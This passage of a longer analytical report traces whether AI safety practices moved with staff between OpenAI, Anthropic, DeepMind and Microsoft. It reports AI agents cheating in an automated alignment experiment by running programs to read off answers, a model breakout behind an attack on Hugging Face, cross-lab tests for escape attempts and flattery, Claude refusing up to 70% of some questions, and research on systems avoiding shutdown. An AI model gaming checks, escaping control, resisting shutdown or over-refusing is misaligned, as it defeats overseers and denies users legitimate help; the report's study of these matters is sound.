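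Lempel added that a count of seven gives every member equal weight. Paul Christiano, the team's leader, left OpenAI but didn't join Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei, executives who had overseen or guided the team's work, left to found Anthropic. The count also excluded Olah, Clark and the policy staff. Lempel warned readers not to rely too heavily on his own list, since he had no inside view of OpenAI and hadn't recorded its new hires as carefully as its departures. Hilton then edited his post to say that the count wasn't meant to fully describe the split.

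The three agreed on the facts about the team but disagreed about what to count. Hilton's count is better for judging whether a research practice survived, because the people on the team did the research. Habryka and Lempel's is more useful for judging whether a safety norm survived. An engineer who refuses to launch an untested model helps enforce the norm whatever team they are on, and a vice president who refuses has more effect. By their count, OpenAI may have kept most of its alignment researchers and still lost many of the people most able to make others take safety seriously.

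OpenAI also replaced some of what it lost. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead alignment research. In an August 2022 post, Hilton put the number of alignment researchers at about 30, compared with roughly 100 people working to make models more capable. Hilton worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft. In March 2026 he warned that many of its claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders tend to make misleading statements, but he still roughly endorsed a 2024 review of how accurate the post had been when he wrote it.

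### Interpretability and human feedback

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, for instance which features of an image make a particular artificial neuron respond. Olah led this work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hilton wrote that most of this work at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's old team had stayed, but most of them had moved on to other subjects.

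Interpretability research fits the conditions for transfer better than any other practice. OpenAI had it, a person who led it left, and it appeared at a new company. It also faded at OpenAI, which would have had no reason to stop if Anthropic had only copied published papers. The people who stayed at OpenAI presumably still knew how to do the research, so the practice seems to have depended less on their skills than on a leader who wanted it done and could get it staffed.

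However, Olah had brought the practice to OpenAI himself, having done similar research at Google Brain. It may be more accurate to say that he took his own research program to Anthropic than that OpenAI passed on a practice. There is also little sign that anyone at OpenAI regarded interpretability as a duty. Its staff let the work lapse and, as far as is known, nobody treated this as a breach, which would be odd if a norm had required the work.

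The loss was not permanent either. In May 2023 OpenAI published a method in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of what the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to. Two of the researchers who developed it, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had worked with Olah at OpenAI. Their knowledge had stayed at OpenAI for two years with little use, and the company began using it again under Leike.

Training from human feedback had a different history. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike and Amodei, published the method in 2017. OpenAI kept using it after the split. Hilton lists several projects from these years, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions,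 and WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. Anthropic also adopted the method, and in 2022 described using it to make an assistant both helpful and harmless.

The founders almost certainly brought practical knowledge of training models with human feedback, because some of them had helped to develop the method. But Anthropic would probably have used it anyway, since it was described in a public 2017 paper and makes a model pleasant enough to sell as well as less likely to do harm. DeepMind trained a chatbot the same way in 2022. The fifth condition, that no common cause explains the match, therefore fails. A useful, published practice can also spread without its specialists changing labs. None of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team had gone to Anthropic by August 2022, yet both companies were doing this work.

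### Cautious release and policy work

Several of the people who left had pressed OpenAI to be more careful about what it made public. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in *The Information*, describes Amodei pushing for reviews of "information hazards", findings that could do harm if they spread, while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research openly. He made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He also wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

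As policy director, Clark could sometimes block plans. According to Roose, Altman proposed in 2020 to give the rapper Kanye West access to the private test of GPT-3, and Clark blocked it. The episode is small, but it shows someone enforcing a release standard against the chief executive's wishes, which is better evidence of a norm than a written policy.

At Anthropic, Amodei has repeatedly pointed to delayed releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he defended the company's record by saying it had held its Mythos model back for four months. He said such delays cost several hundred million dollars, according to a profile published with the transcript of the Bloomberg Originals interview. These decisions are expensive, and by 2026 Anthropic had thousands of employees, most of whom had never worked at OpenAI. Some expectation of caution has evidently lasted beyond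 the small company the founding group started.

But Amodei was still in charge when Anthropic made these decisions. Staff may have accepted the delays because they would have objected to an earlier release, or because the chief executive ordered the delays. The Mythos delay also came almost six years after the split, when models were far more dangerous and every lab had more reason to hesitate. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra the same year. If both labs now hold back models that worry them, the danger itself could be the reason.

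Treating OpenAI as the source is also a problem because Amodei was wary of publicity before he worked there. Hagey and Jin describe an argument in early 2016 at the San Francisco house he shared with his sister and Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism. This movement was one of the first communities to take the dangers of powerful AI seriously. Brockman argued that AI developers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress, and he and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the boldest forecasts was wise. Amodei joined OpenAI some months later. That same year he and Olah published a paper on concrete safety problems, which the two had written at Google with Christiano and others.

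Selection therefore explains a good deal of Anthropic's caution. People who already shared a cautious view gathered at OpenAI, found that its leaders didn't share enough of it, and left together. Their caution seems to predate their time at OpenAI, though working there may have taught them how to apply it to a real model when customers are waiting and the chief executive wants to launch.

Policy work is somewhat better evidence that norms moved with staff. A research start-up with a few dozen staff doesn't normally need people to work on government policy and the social effects of its products. OpenAI had employed such people early on, and Anthropic had Clark, Askell and Hernandez almost from its first months. Because this unusual practice appeared at Anthropic with the people who had run it at OpenAI, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI kept the practice too. Hilton counted about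 15 policy researchers there in 2022, some of whom advised its leaders on avoiding existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

### Scaling, and the case against the founders

The founders' best-known work at OpenAI was on making models larger. In 2017, Roose reports, Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that a model's intelligence depends mostly on its scale. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei were among the authors of a paper that put numbers on the idea. They found that a language model's prediction error, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows, provided that it also has enough data and computing power:

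loss ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% lower loss (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). Other formulas in the paper related the loss to data and computing power. A lab could use these formulas to predict how much a bigger model would improve before paying for it. Later that year, results from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, supported the general approach.

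Scaling isn't a safety practice, but it moved with the same people at least as easily as safety practices did. In a statement that Matuschak quotes, Anthropic announced its first big funding round in May 2021 and said it wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". If scaling and interpretability both moved with their leading researchers, this shows that experts take their expertise with them, but it is weak evidence on whether safety norms are especially likely to spread.

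Scaling also spread without the founders. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there in favor of large language models. DeepMind put more resources into them only after OpenAI showed what GPT-3 could do. Irving's arrival may have made DeepMind more receptive to the idea, but OpenAI's success appears to have been the deciding factor.

Critics within the AI safety community think that the scaling work undermines Anthropic's account of its origins. They argue that the people who left OpenAI in the name of safety had done more than almost anyone to create the danger. Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. When colleagues suggested increasing the size of models gradually, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. His group then published the scaling curves, which showed competitors where to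 spend their money. These critics believe the founders brought to Anthropic a habit of building the most powerful model they could and calling it safety research. Some also argue that founding a second lab sped up the race. Reuters reporting carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) gives them some support: after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman ordered staff to hurry, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

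Amodei had two reasons for scaling at the time. He thought researchers could have a meaningful exchange with a model about human values only if it was good at language, so safety work on human feedback needed stronger models. He also expected other companies to build such models anyway, and if OpenAI built them first, it could keep them private while it worked on making them safe. So he wanted to scale quickly but release models slowly. His defenders also note that he led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, and that Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, all backed the bigger models.

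The critics have a good answer to the claim that someone else would have done it. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT models are based on, but didn't commit heavily to very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders in late 2022. That suggests a delay of a few years was possible, though nobody can say how long it would have lasted. The argument for keeping a lead is even weaker in hindsight. It depended on whoever was ahead being able to wait, but Amodei didn't control OpenAI's releases, as he later complained.

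But the critics' case doesn't show that the founders had no safety norm to bring with them. They evidently believed that a careful lab should build dangerous models early and release them slowly, not that it should refrain from building them. Amodei was making this argument about GPT-3 in 2019, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos in 2026 followed the same pattern. The norm of building early is much easier to confirm than the norm of releasing slowly, because Anthropic had commercial reasons to build quickly and would have done so whether or not anyone felt obliged to.

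### Anthropic's corporate form and trust

Some of Anthropic's most distinctive features can't have come from OpenAI, because OpenAI didn't have them. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei, in his last weeks at OpenAI, wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, tried to improve the world by building and selling products. Public-good companies would study safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

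The founders set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it announced a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic gave them the power to choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, was one of the first trustees.

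OpenAI had already tried to stop investors from overriding its mission, but by different means from those Anthropic's founders chose. Its highest authority was a nonprofit's board, and investors in its commercial arm signed papers accepting that the mission took precedence over any duty to make a profit, as Hilton explained. Anthropic's founders may have distrusted this arrangement because of the quarrel over the Microsoft deal, since Amodei had seen a clause in an investment contract undercut a promise in OpenAI's charter. That link is plausible but unproven. The trust came more than two years after the split, when Anthropic was raising large sums and had its own reasons to reassure people.

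Craig Johnson, a Silicon Valley lawyer, is a close parallel to Anthropic's founders because he left Wilson Sonsini partly to organize a law firm differently. A founder's old employer can shape the new organization by serving as a warning. This is an effect of people moving, but it isn't a transfer of norms, and a survey of only the similarities between OpenAI and Anthropic would miss it.

Anthropic's structure hasn't kept it close to the company its founders imagined. According to Roose, Amodei's 2021 founding plan was for a safety lab of about 50 people. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $70 billion a year (ifeng). *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an interview in which Amodei admitted that the company struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure. Its managers now face much the same pressure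 that he objected to at OpenAI.

Amodei also seems to have dropped one of his own demands when he moved. At OpenAI, he wanted the safety team to be able to veto a release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decision on whether safeguards were good enough. The safety team could advise them but had no veto. Amodei may have wanted the veto at OpenAI mainly because he didn't trust the person making the decisions, which was no longer a concern once he was making them himself at Anthropic.

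## Specialists and managers who join an existing lab

Dario Amodei had to ask for a safety veto at OpenAI, but he could write the rules himself at Anthropic. People who join an existing lab are usually in the position he had at OpenAI. Their new colleagues already have habits, other managers control the money, and someone else decides when a model is ready to launch.

Rank helps a newcomer spread safety norms, because a manager can change what a team does each day. But a manager also needs people and computing power. In 2023 OpenAI put Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, wrote that OpenAI never delivered the resources it had promised.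 Even a manager with a large budget may have no power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and must then persuade someone who does.

### Staff flows between the labs

Most staff who moved between the large labs went to Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks hiring in technology, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, also reports SignalFire's finding that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

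These figures are an investor's estimates, not the labs' personnel records. They cover engineers in general, and safety staff may move quite differently.

If the ratios count moves, they also depend on the size of each company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If 80 engineers go from OpenAI to Anthropic and 10 go the other way, the ratio of moves is 8 to 1. But the 80 are 4% of OpenAI's engineers and the 10 are 2% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI is only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic.

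Concern about safety probably explains some of the imbalance. Lazzaro thought Leike's move showed that a lab's record on safety could help it recruit. But Nolan also mentioned the freedom Anthropic gives researchers, its flexible working arrangements and the popularity of its Claude models with software developers. An engineer who moved for those reasons might bring no particular view about safety.

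Staff moving mostly in one direction between two labs could still help norms spread, because people from the same lab can reinforce each other's habits. Several of OpenAI's former safety staff have worked together at Anthropic, some of them under Leike.

### Jan Leike's research program

When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would look for ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to check directly (scalable oversight). It would also study weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable model is used to train a more capable one, as a stand-in for humans teaching an AI smarter than they are. Its third subject was automated alignment research, which means getting AI systems to do some of the safety research. Lazzaro observed that the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one.

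Anthropic was already working on scalable oversight before Leike arrived. Samuel Bowman, Amanda Askell and others there published a paper on measuring progress in it in 2022, a year and a half before he joined. Weak-to-strong generalization is a better candidate for work that moved with staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the method in a December 2023 paper, and Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote it, later worked on the same problem at Anthropic.

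Their main result there came in April 2026. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they and three co-authors combined two of the subjects Leike had announced, by asking whether AI agents could find better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. The team scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

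Suppose the weak model gets 60% of a test right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23, which would be 64.6% of answers right in the example. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had a workspace and a different starting idea, and all nine could post their findings to a shared forum. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, or 79.4% in the example. Their best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) but less well on code (0.47).

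The agents sometimes cheated. On some coding problems, the strong model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but an agent found that it could run the program and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the experiment's cost at about $18,000. That is trivial for a large lab, so the experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic would give Leike's program the share of computing power that OpenAI promised but failed to deliver.

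In August 2026 Anthropic released a follow-up to this research, in which AI agents trained models to avoid common failures such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The follow-up's introduction credits the idea of automating alignment research to a 2023 text that Leike and Sutskever wrote at OpenAI.

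Leike clearly continued his program at Anthropic with at least one of the same colleagues, and they acknowledged building on the earlier work. Anthropic could have done some of this by imitation, since OpenAI had published its method, but the people who developed the method resumed the work themselves.

It is less clear that the program changed how Anthropic trains its products. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's regular training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set up the trial poorly, and they tested only one method, so a later attempt may go better.

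Another new practice did reach Anthropic's products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4, released a year after Leike arrived, was the first model family that Anthropic checked for signs of misbehavior during training. The checks found several problems early enough for staff to work on them. Leike is one of the paper's authors, but so are Bowman, Askell and Chris Olah, who were all at Anthropic before him. There is also little sign that OpenAI had such a practice when he left. Leike may well have helped to start it, but if so, he developed it with colleagues at Anthropic rather than bringing it from OpenAI.

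None of this shows that a norm moved. Showing that would require evidence that, for example, Anthropic's staff had defended the work against a deadline or a budget cut.

### John Schulman's six months

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024. He had led the work that turned OpenAI's raw language models into usable assistants, and had taken over responsibility for alignment research when Leike left. The two had also co-authored a 2023 paper on checking each step of a model's reasoning. This shared history gave them a good chance of recreating their old workplace at Anthropic, if former colleagues can do that.

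Schulman had left again by February 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. He then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

He may have taught his colleagues a good deal in six months, since he knew as much as almost anyone about training models from human feedback. But Anthropic had used that method since its early days, and it is hard to attribute any public change in its safety practices to him.

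Schulman also didn't present his move as a protest. In his farewell message he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Leike, who had run the same research three months earlier, had said nearly the opposite. Since two people in such similar jobs disagreed about whether their employer took safety seriously, outsiders should be careful about inferring a lab's norms from one person's reasons for leaving.

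### Andrea Vallone and users in distress

Andrea Vallone brought more specific expertise to Anthropic. She spent three years at OpenAI and built its "model policy" research team, which studied how models should behave in difficult situations. Field (2026) reports in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that she worked on the release of GPT-4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models. In her last year there, she led the research on users in distress, a subject she said had "almost no established precedents".

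By the time she left, some teenagers had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, several families had sued, and a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing. Safeguards also tended to weaken during long conversations, the kind a lonely or distressed person is most likely to have.

In January 2026 Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike. Her expertise is probably hard to learn from published papers. A model that sends everyone who mentions sadness to a crisis line will annoy people who only want to talk, while one that keeps chatting may miss an emergency. Someone who has watched a model make both mistakes with hundreds of millions of users will have a better sense of when it should refer someone to a crisis line.

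However, Anthropic already had an approach to the problem. In December 2025, a month before Vallone arrived, it published an account of how it protects users who mention suicide or self-harm. One of her best-known techniques is rule-based rewards, which she helped develop and which scores a model's answers against explicit rules. Since 2022, Anthropic had used a closely related method, constitutional AI, which trains models with written principles.

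When Vallone joined, Bowman, by then a leader of the alignment team, said he was proud of "how seriously Anthropic is taking the problem" of how an AI should behave. If he was right, Anthropic hired her because it already cared about the subject, which is employer selection. Vallone described her new work as shaping Claude's behavior in "novel contexts", so it may not center on users in distress. To show that she changed Anthropic's practice, someone would need to compare how Claude handled conversations with distressed users before and after she joined, and find out who had argued for any change.

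OpenAI still had staff working on the problem four months after Vallone started at Anthropic. Its safety page lists a May 2026 post on helping ChatGPT recognize the context of sensitive conversations, though a post is weak evidence of how much effort continued.

### Dylan Scandinaro at OpenAI

In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic, where he had worked on AGI safety, to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Most moves go in the other direction, and his new job is more powerful than Vallone's.

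OpenAI had trouble keeping anyone in the post. Aleksander Madry held it until July 2024, when the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for AGI readiness resigns* (2024). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team because he missed hands-on work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the job with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, according to Tang's *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*.

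Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and said the two of them would make changes across the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* also quotes Scandinaro's announcement, in which he warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was "not much time". He had a senior title, an existing team and the chief executive's public support, which is about as good a position as any newcomer could expect.

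But he didn't have the final say over releases. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes that decision and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards are in place. The chief executive or that delegate also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can make decisions without waiting for the group's advice.

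Anthropic had no safety-team veto for Scandinaro to bring either. Any norm he brought would have to be less formal, such as an expectation that executives give written reasons when they reject a safety recommendation.

Little in OpenAI's published rules changed while he ran the team. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it wrote that the existing Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Staff could still have changed how they ran tests or argued about results, but outsiders would be unlikely to see such changes within a few months.

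Events that summer also make his influence hard to judge. OpenAI's staff took months to notice the breakout that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Scandinaro led the team most concerned with catastrophic risk for part of that time, but he had inherited the testing systems, and other people may have been responsible for securing them.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI had merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president earlier that month, as Stan reported.

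OpenAI denied the report on August 18. A spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. They all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for repeating the original claim. According to its correction, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. An update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report at that point.

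In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and Scandinaro is not in charge of all of them. The accounts disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, an undated job advertisement that was still online in October 2026, supports the company's account. It describes a Preparedness team that was hiring and whose work included measuring dangerous abilities, planning safeguards and maintaining the framework. This isn't conclusive, because companies don't always update such pages promptly.

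The reorganization may have been sensible. The Next Web pointed out that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers are more likely to catch a problem early. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman made a similar case, saying that the company needed stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

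Another, less flattering explanation is commercial pressure. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the main ChatGPT business. One person told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among employees that the company wasn't focused enough. The Next Web raised the concern that nobody with a view of all the risks would still have the standing to object to a launch, and that the decision now lay with people in the teams shipping the product. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain oversees all the areas, but she has many other duties, whereas the head of preparedness had only this one.

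The new arrangement was tested about a week after the reported breakup. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards even before release. OpenAI slowed Astra's development.

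The practice doesn't seem to have depended on Scandinaro, since the rule existed before he arrived and staff applied it after he had stopped leading the team. In his five months, he may have helped prepare the evaluations or made colleagues more willing to act on a bad result, though no document records either. But the public evidence is at least as consistent with the lab following its own rules as with him bringing a norm from Anthropic.

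Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI, where he now works on the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. His new job is narrower, but its subject may be more important than the rest of his old one. By mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day OpenAI's human researchers worked, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can choose and pursue its own research questions by March 2028.

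If Scandinaro brings something from Anthropic, it could show up here, where OpenAI has fewer settled habits. One possible sign is that OpenAI's job advertisement includes helping to maintain "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, among the duties of new researchers. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy had required something similar before the company would let models automate much of its research. But British government researchers had been recommending safety cases to every lab, and nuclear engineers have used them for decades, so OpenAI could easily have found the idea elsewhere. In the advertisement, OpenAI also expects researchers to win the support of other staff when necessary. Scandinaro presumably has to do more of that himself now that he no longer runs the team.

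### When the two labs tested each other's models

Former colleagues at rival labs might also spread norms by cooperating, without anyone changing jobs again. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both labs relaxed some safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved, and both published their findings on August 27.

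Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to escape human control. It found that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI studied, among other things, how often Claude made up facts. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more wrong answers.

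Personal ties may have made the exercise easier to arrange. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who spoke publicly in favor of it, had worked with Anthropic's founders until 2020. By 2025 Leike led much of Anthropic's alignment research and knew OpenAI's methods well. Former colleagues can settle an awkward question with a phone call, and may trust each other not to use an embarrassing result for marketing.

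But neither lab credited old friendships in its report, and Anthropic's first author, Bowman, had come from New York University. The labs also needed less trust than it might seem, because both already sold access to their models and only had to agree on the terms. Their shared history hadn't led to such an exercise in the previous four years, and it didn't prevent quarrels. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

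The professional explanation is at least as plausible, because by 2025 safety researchers at both labs read the same papers, worried about the same kinds of misbehavior and wanted outside checks on their own work. An exchange between two labs whose staff had rarely worked together before would help separate these explanations. The exercise also gave each lab a detailed look at the other's tests, so if those tests later became more alike, staff moves would be only one possible reason.

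## Where former Google DeepMind staff took its practices

OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged so many staff that it is hard to tell which of them a shared practice came from. DeepMind's influence is easier to trace because its former staff went to very different organizations: OpenAI, Microsoft, a British government institute, and two start-ups, xAI and the French company Mistral. If people carry norms with them, some of DeepMind's practices should appear at these organizations, at least where its former staff had the power to adopt them.

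### DeepMind's safety practice before they left

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Google never named the board's members. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who ran DeepMind's applied work, made scrutiny more visible in 2016 by appointing a panel of unpaid public figures to review its health projects and publish their criticisms. The following year, Britain's data regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind opened an ethics research unit a few months later.

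DeepMind also had technical safety researchers. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University published a method for building learning systems that don't learn to avoid being switched off. In 2017, DeepMind researchers released a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether a system learns to avoid being switched off or has similar faults.

By 2022 DeepMind could apply such ideas to Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and cited web pages as evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described its training in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Much of the training depended on paid raters, who had to coax the model into saying offensive things. An independent ethics committee reviewed the design of this work and the rates of pay. DeepMind's policy was to pay at least a living wage, and raters could skip upsetting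 tasks without penalty.

To protect the raters, Glaese and colleagues collected fewer examples for the most sensitive rules, such as those against insults and stereotypes. Training then did not make Sparrow better at following those rules. They also reported that training could make the model more biased. On one test, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotyped answer, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. They warned that the rules needed to be expanded substantially before real-world use, and DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public.

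Former DeepMind staff may have known different safety practices, depending on when they left and what they worked on. Suleyman left at the end of 2019, almost three years before Sparrow. DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework only in May 2024, so none of the people discussed here could have taken it with them as a finished policy. DeepMind was also large enough that an engineer who trained game-playing systems might never have sat through an ethics review.

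### Mustafa Suleyman at Inflection and Microsoft

After two years at Google, Suleyman founded Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman and the former DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan. They built Pi, a chatbot meant to be warm and supportive.

Suleyman seems to have taken a lesson about corporate structure from DeepMind to Inflection. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Inflection's founders made it a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic's had done. In 2023 Inflection also promised the White House that outsiders would help test its models before release, but six other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made the same promise that day, so this is weak evidence of DeepMind's influence.

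In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation, but most of the people that structure was supposed to guide now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation.

At Microsoft, Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, has drafted rules for its models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company published for public consultation on September 14, 2026. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the draft covers only the in-house MAI models, not the OpenAI models that Microsoft also sells.

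Microsoft's draft code ranks human control first, above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. It must also count any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Suppose a user asks a model to repair a database, and it can finish only by using a password without permission. Under the code, the model should stop and report that it couldn't do the job.

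The rule on shutdown is the part most likely to have come from DeepMind, where Orseau was studying the problem while Suleyman helped run the company. But Orseau's co-author worked at Oxford, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described the same problem in 2015. By 2026 anyone who followed AI safety would have known about it, so the rule looks more like a norm of the profession than one of DeepMind's.

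Some of the wording suggests Suleyman's own influence. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes a passage on the challenge of "containing, controlling, and aligning such a powerful force" as superintelligent AI. Containment was the main theme of *The Coming Wave*, the book he published in 2023, after leaving both DeepMind and Google. He may have formed the idea at DeepMind, but he chose to keep it at two later employers.

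The code's format has a closer precedent at Anthropic, which had published a constitution for Claude years earlier. Suleyman described the code to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. DeepMind's Sparrow had written rules too, but Suleyman had left by then. Microsoft's staff spent only five or six months on the draft, so they started about two years after he arrived. By then the whole industry was worried about models that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task, and this shared concern could explain much of the code without any influence from DeepMind.

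The code is also not yet a practice, since Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it. Fox Business' *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft AI built its current models for reasoning, coding, images and speech without the code. It is unknown, perhaps even to its staff, whether they would delay a profitable model that broke one of these rules.

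### Mia Glaese and training against written rules

Mia Glaese (credited as Amelia Glaese) was one of four equal first authors of DeepMind's Sparrow paper and one of its two technical leads. She helped build the part of the system that detected broken rules. She later moved to OpenAI, which then published a similar method called rule-based rewards.

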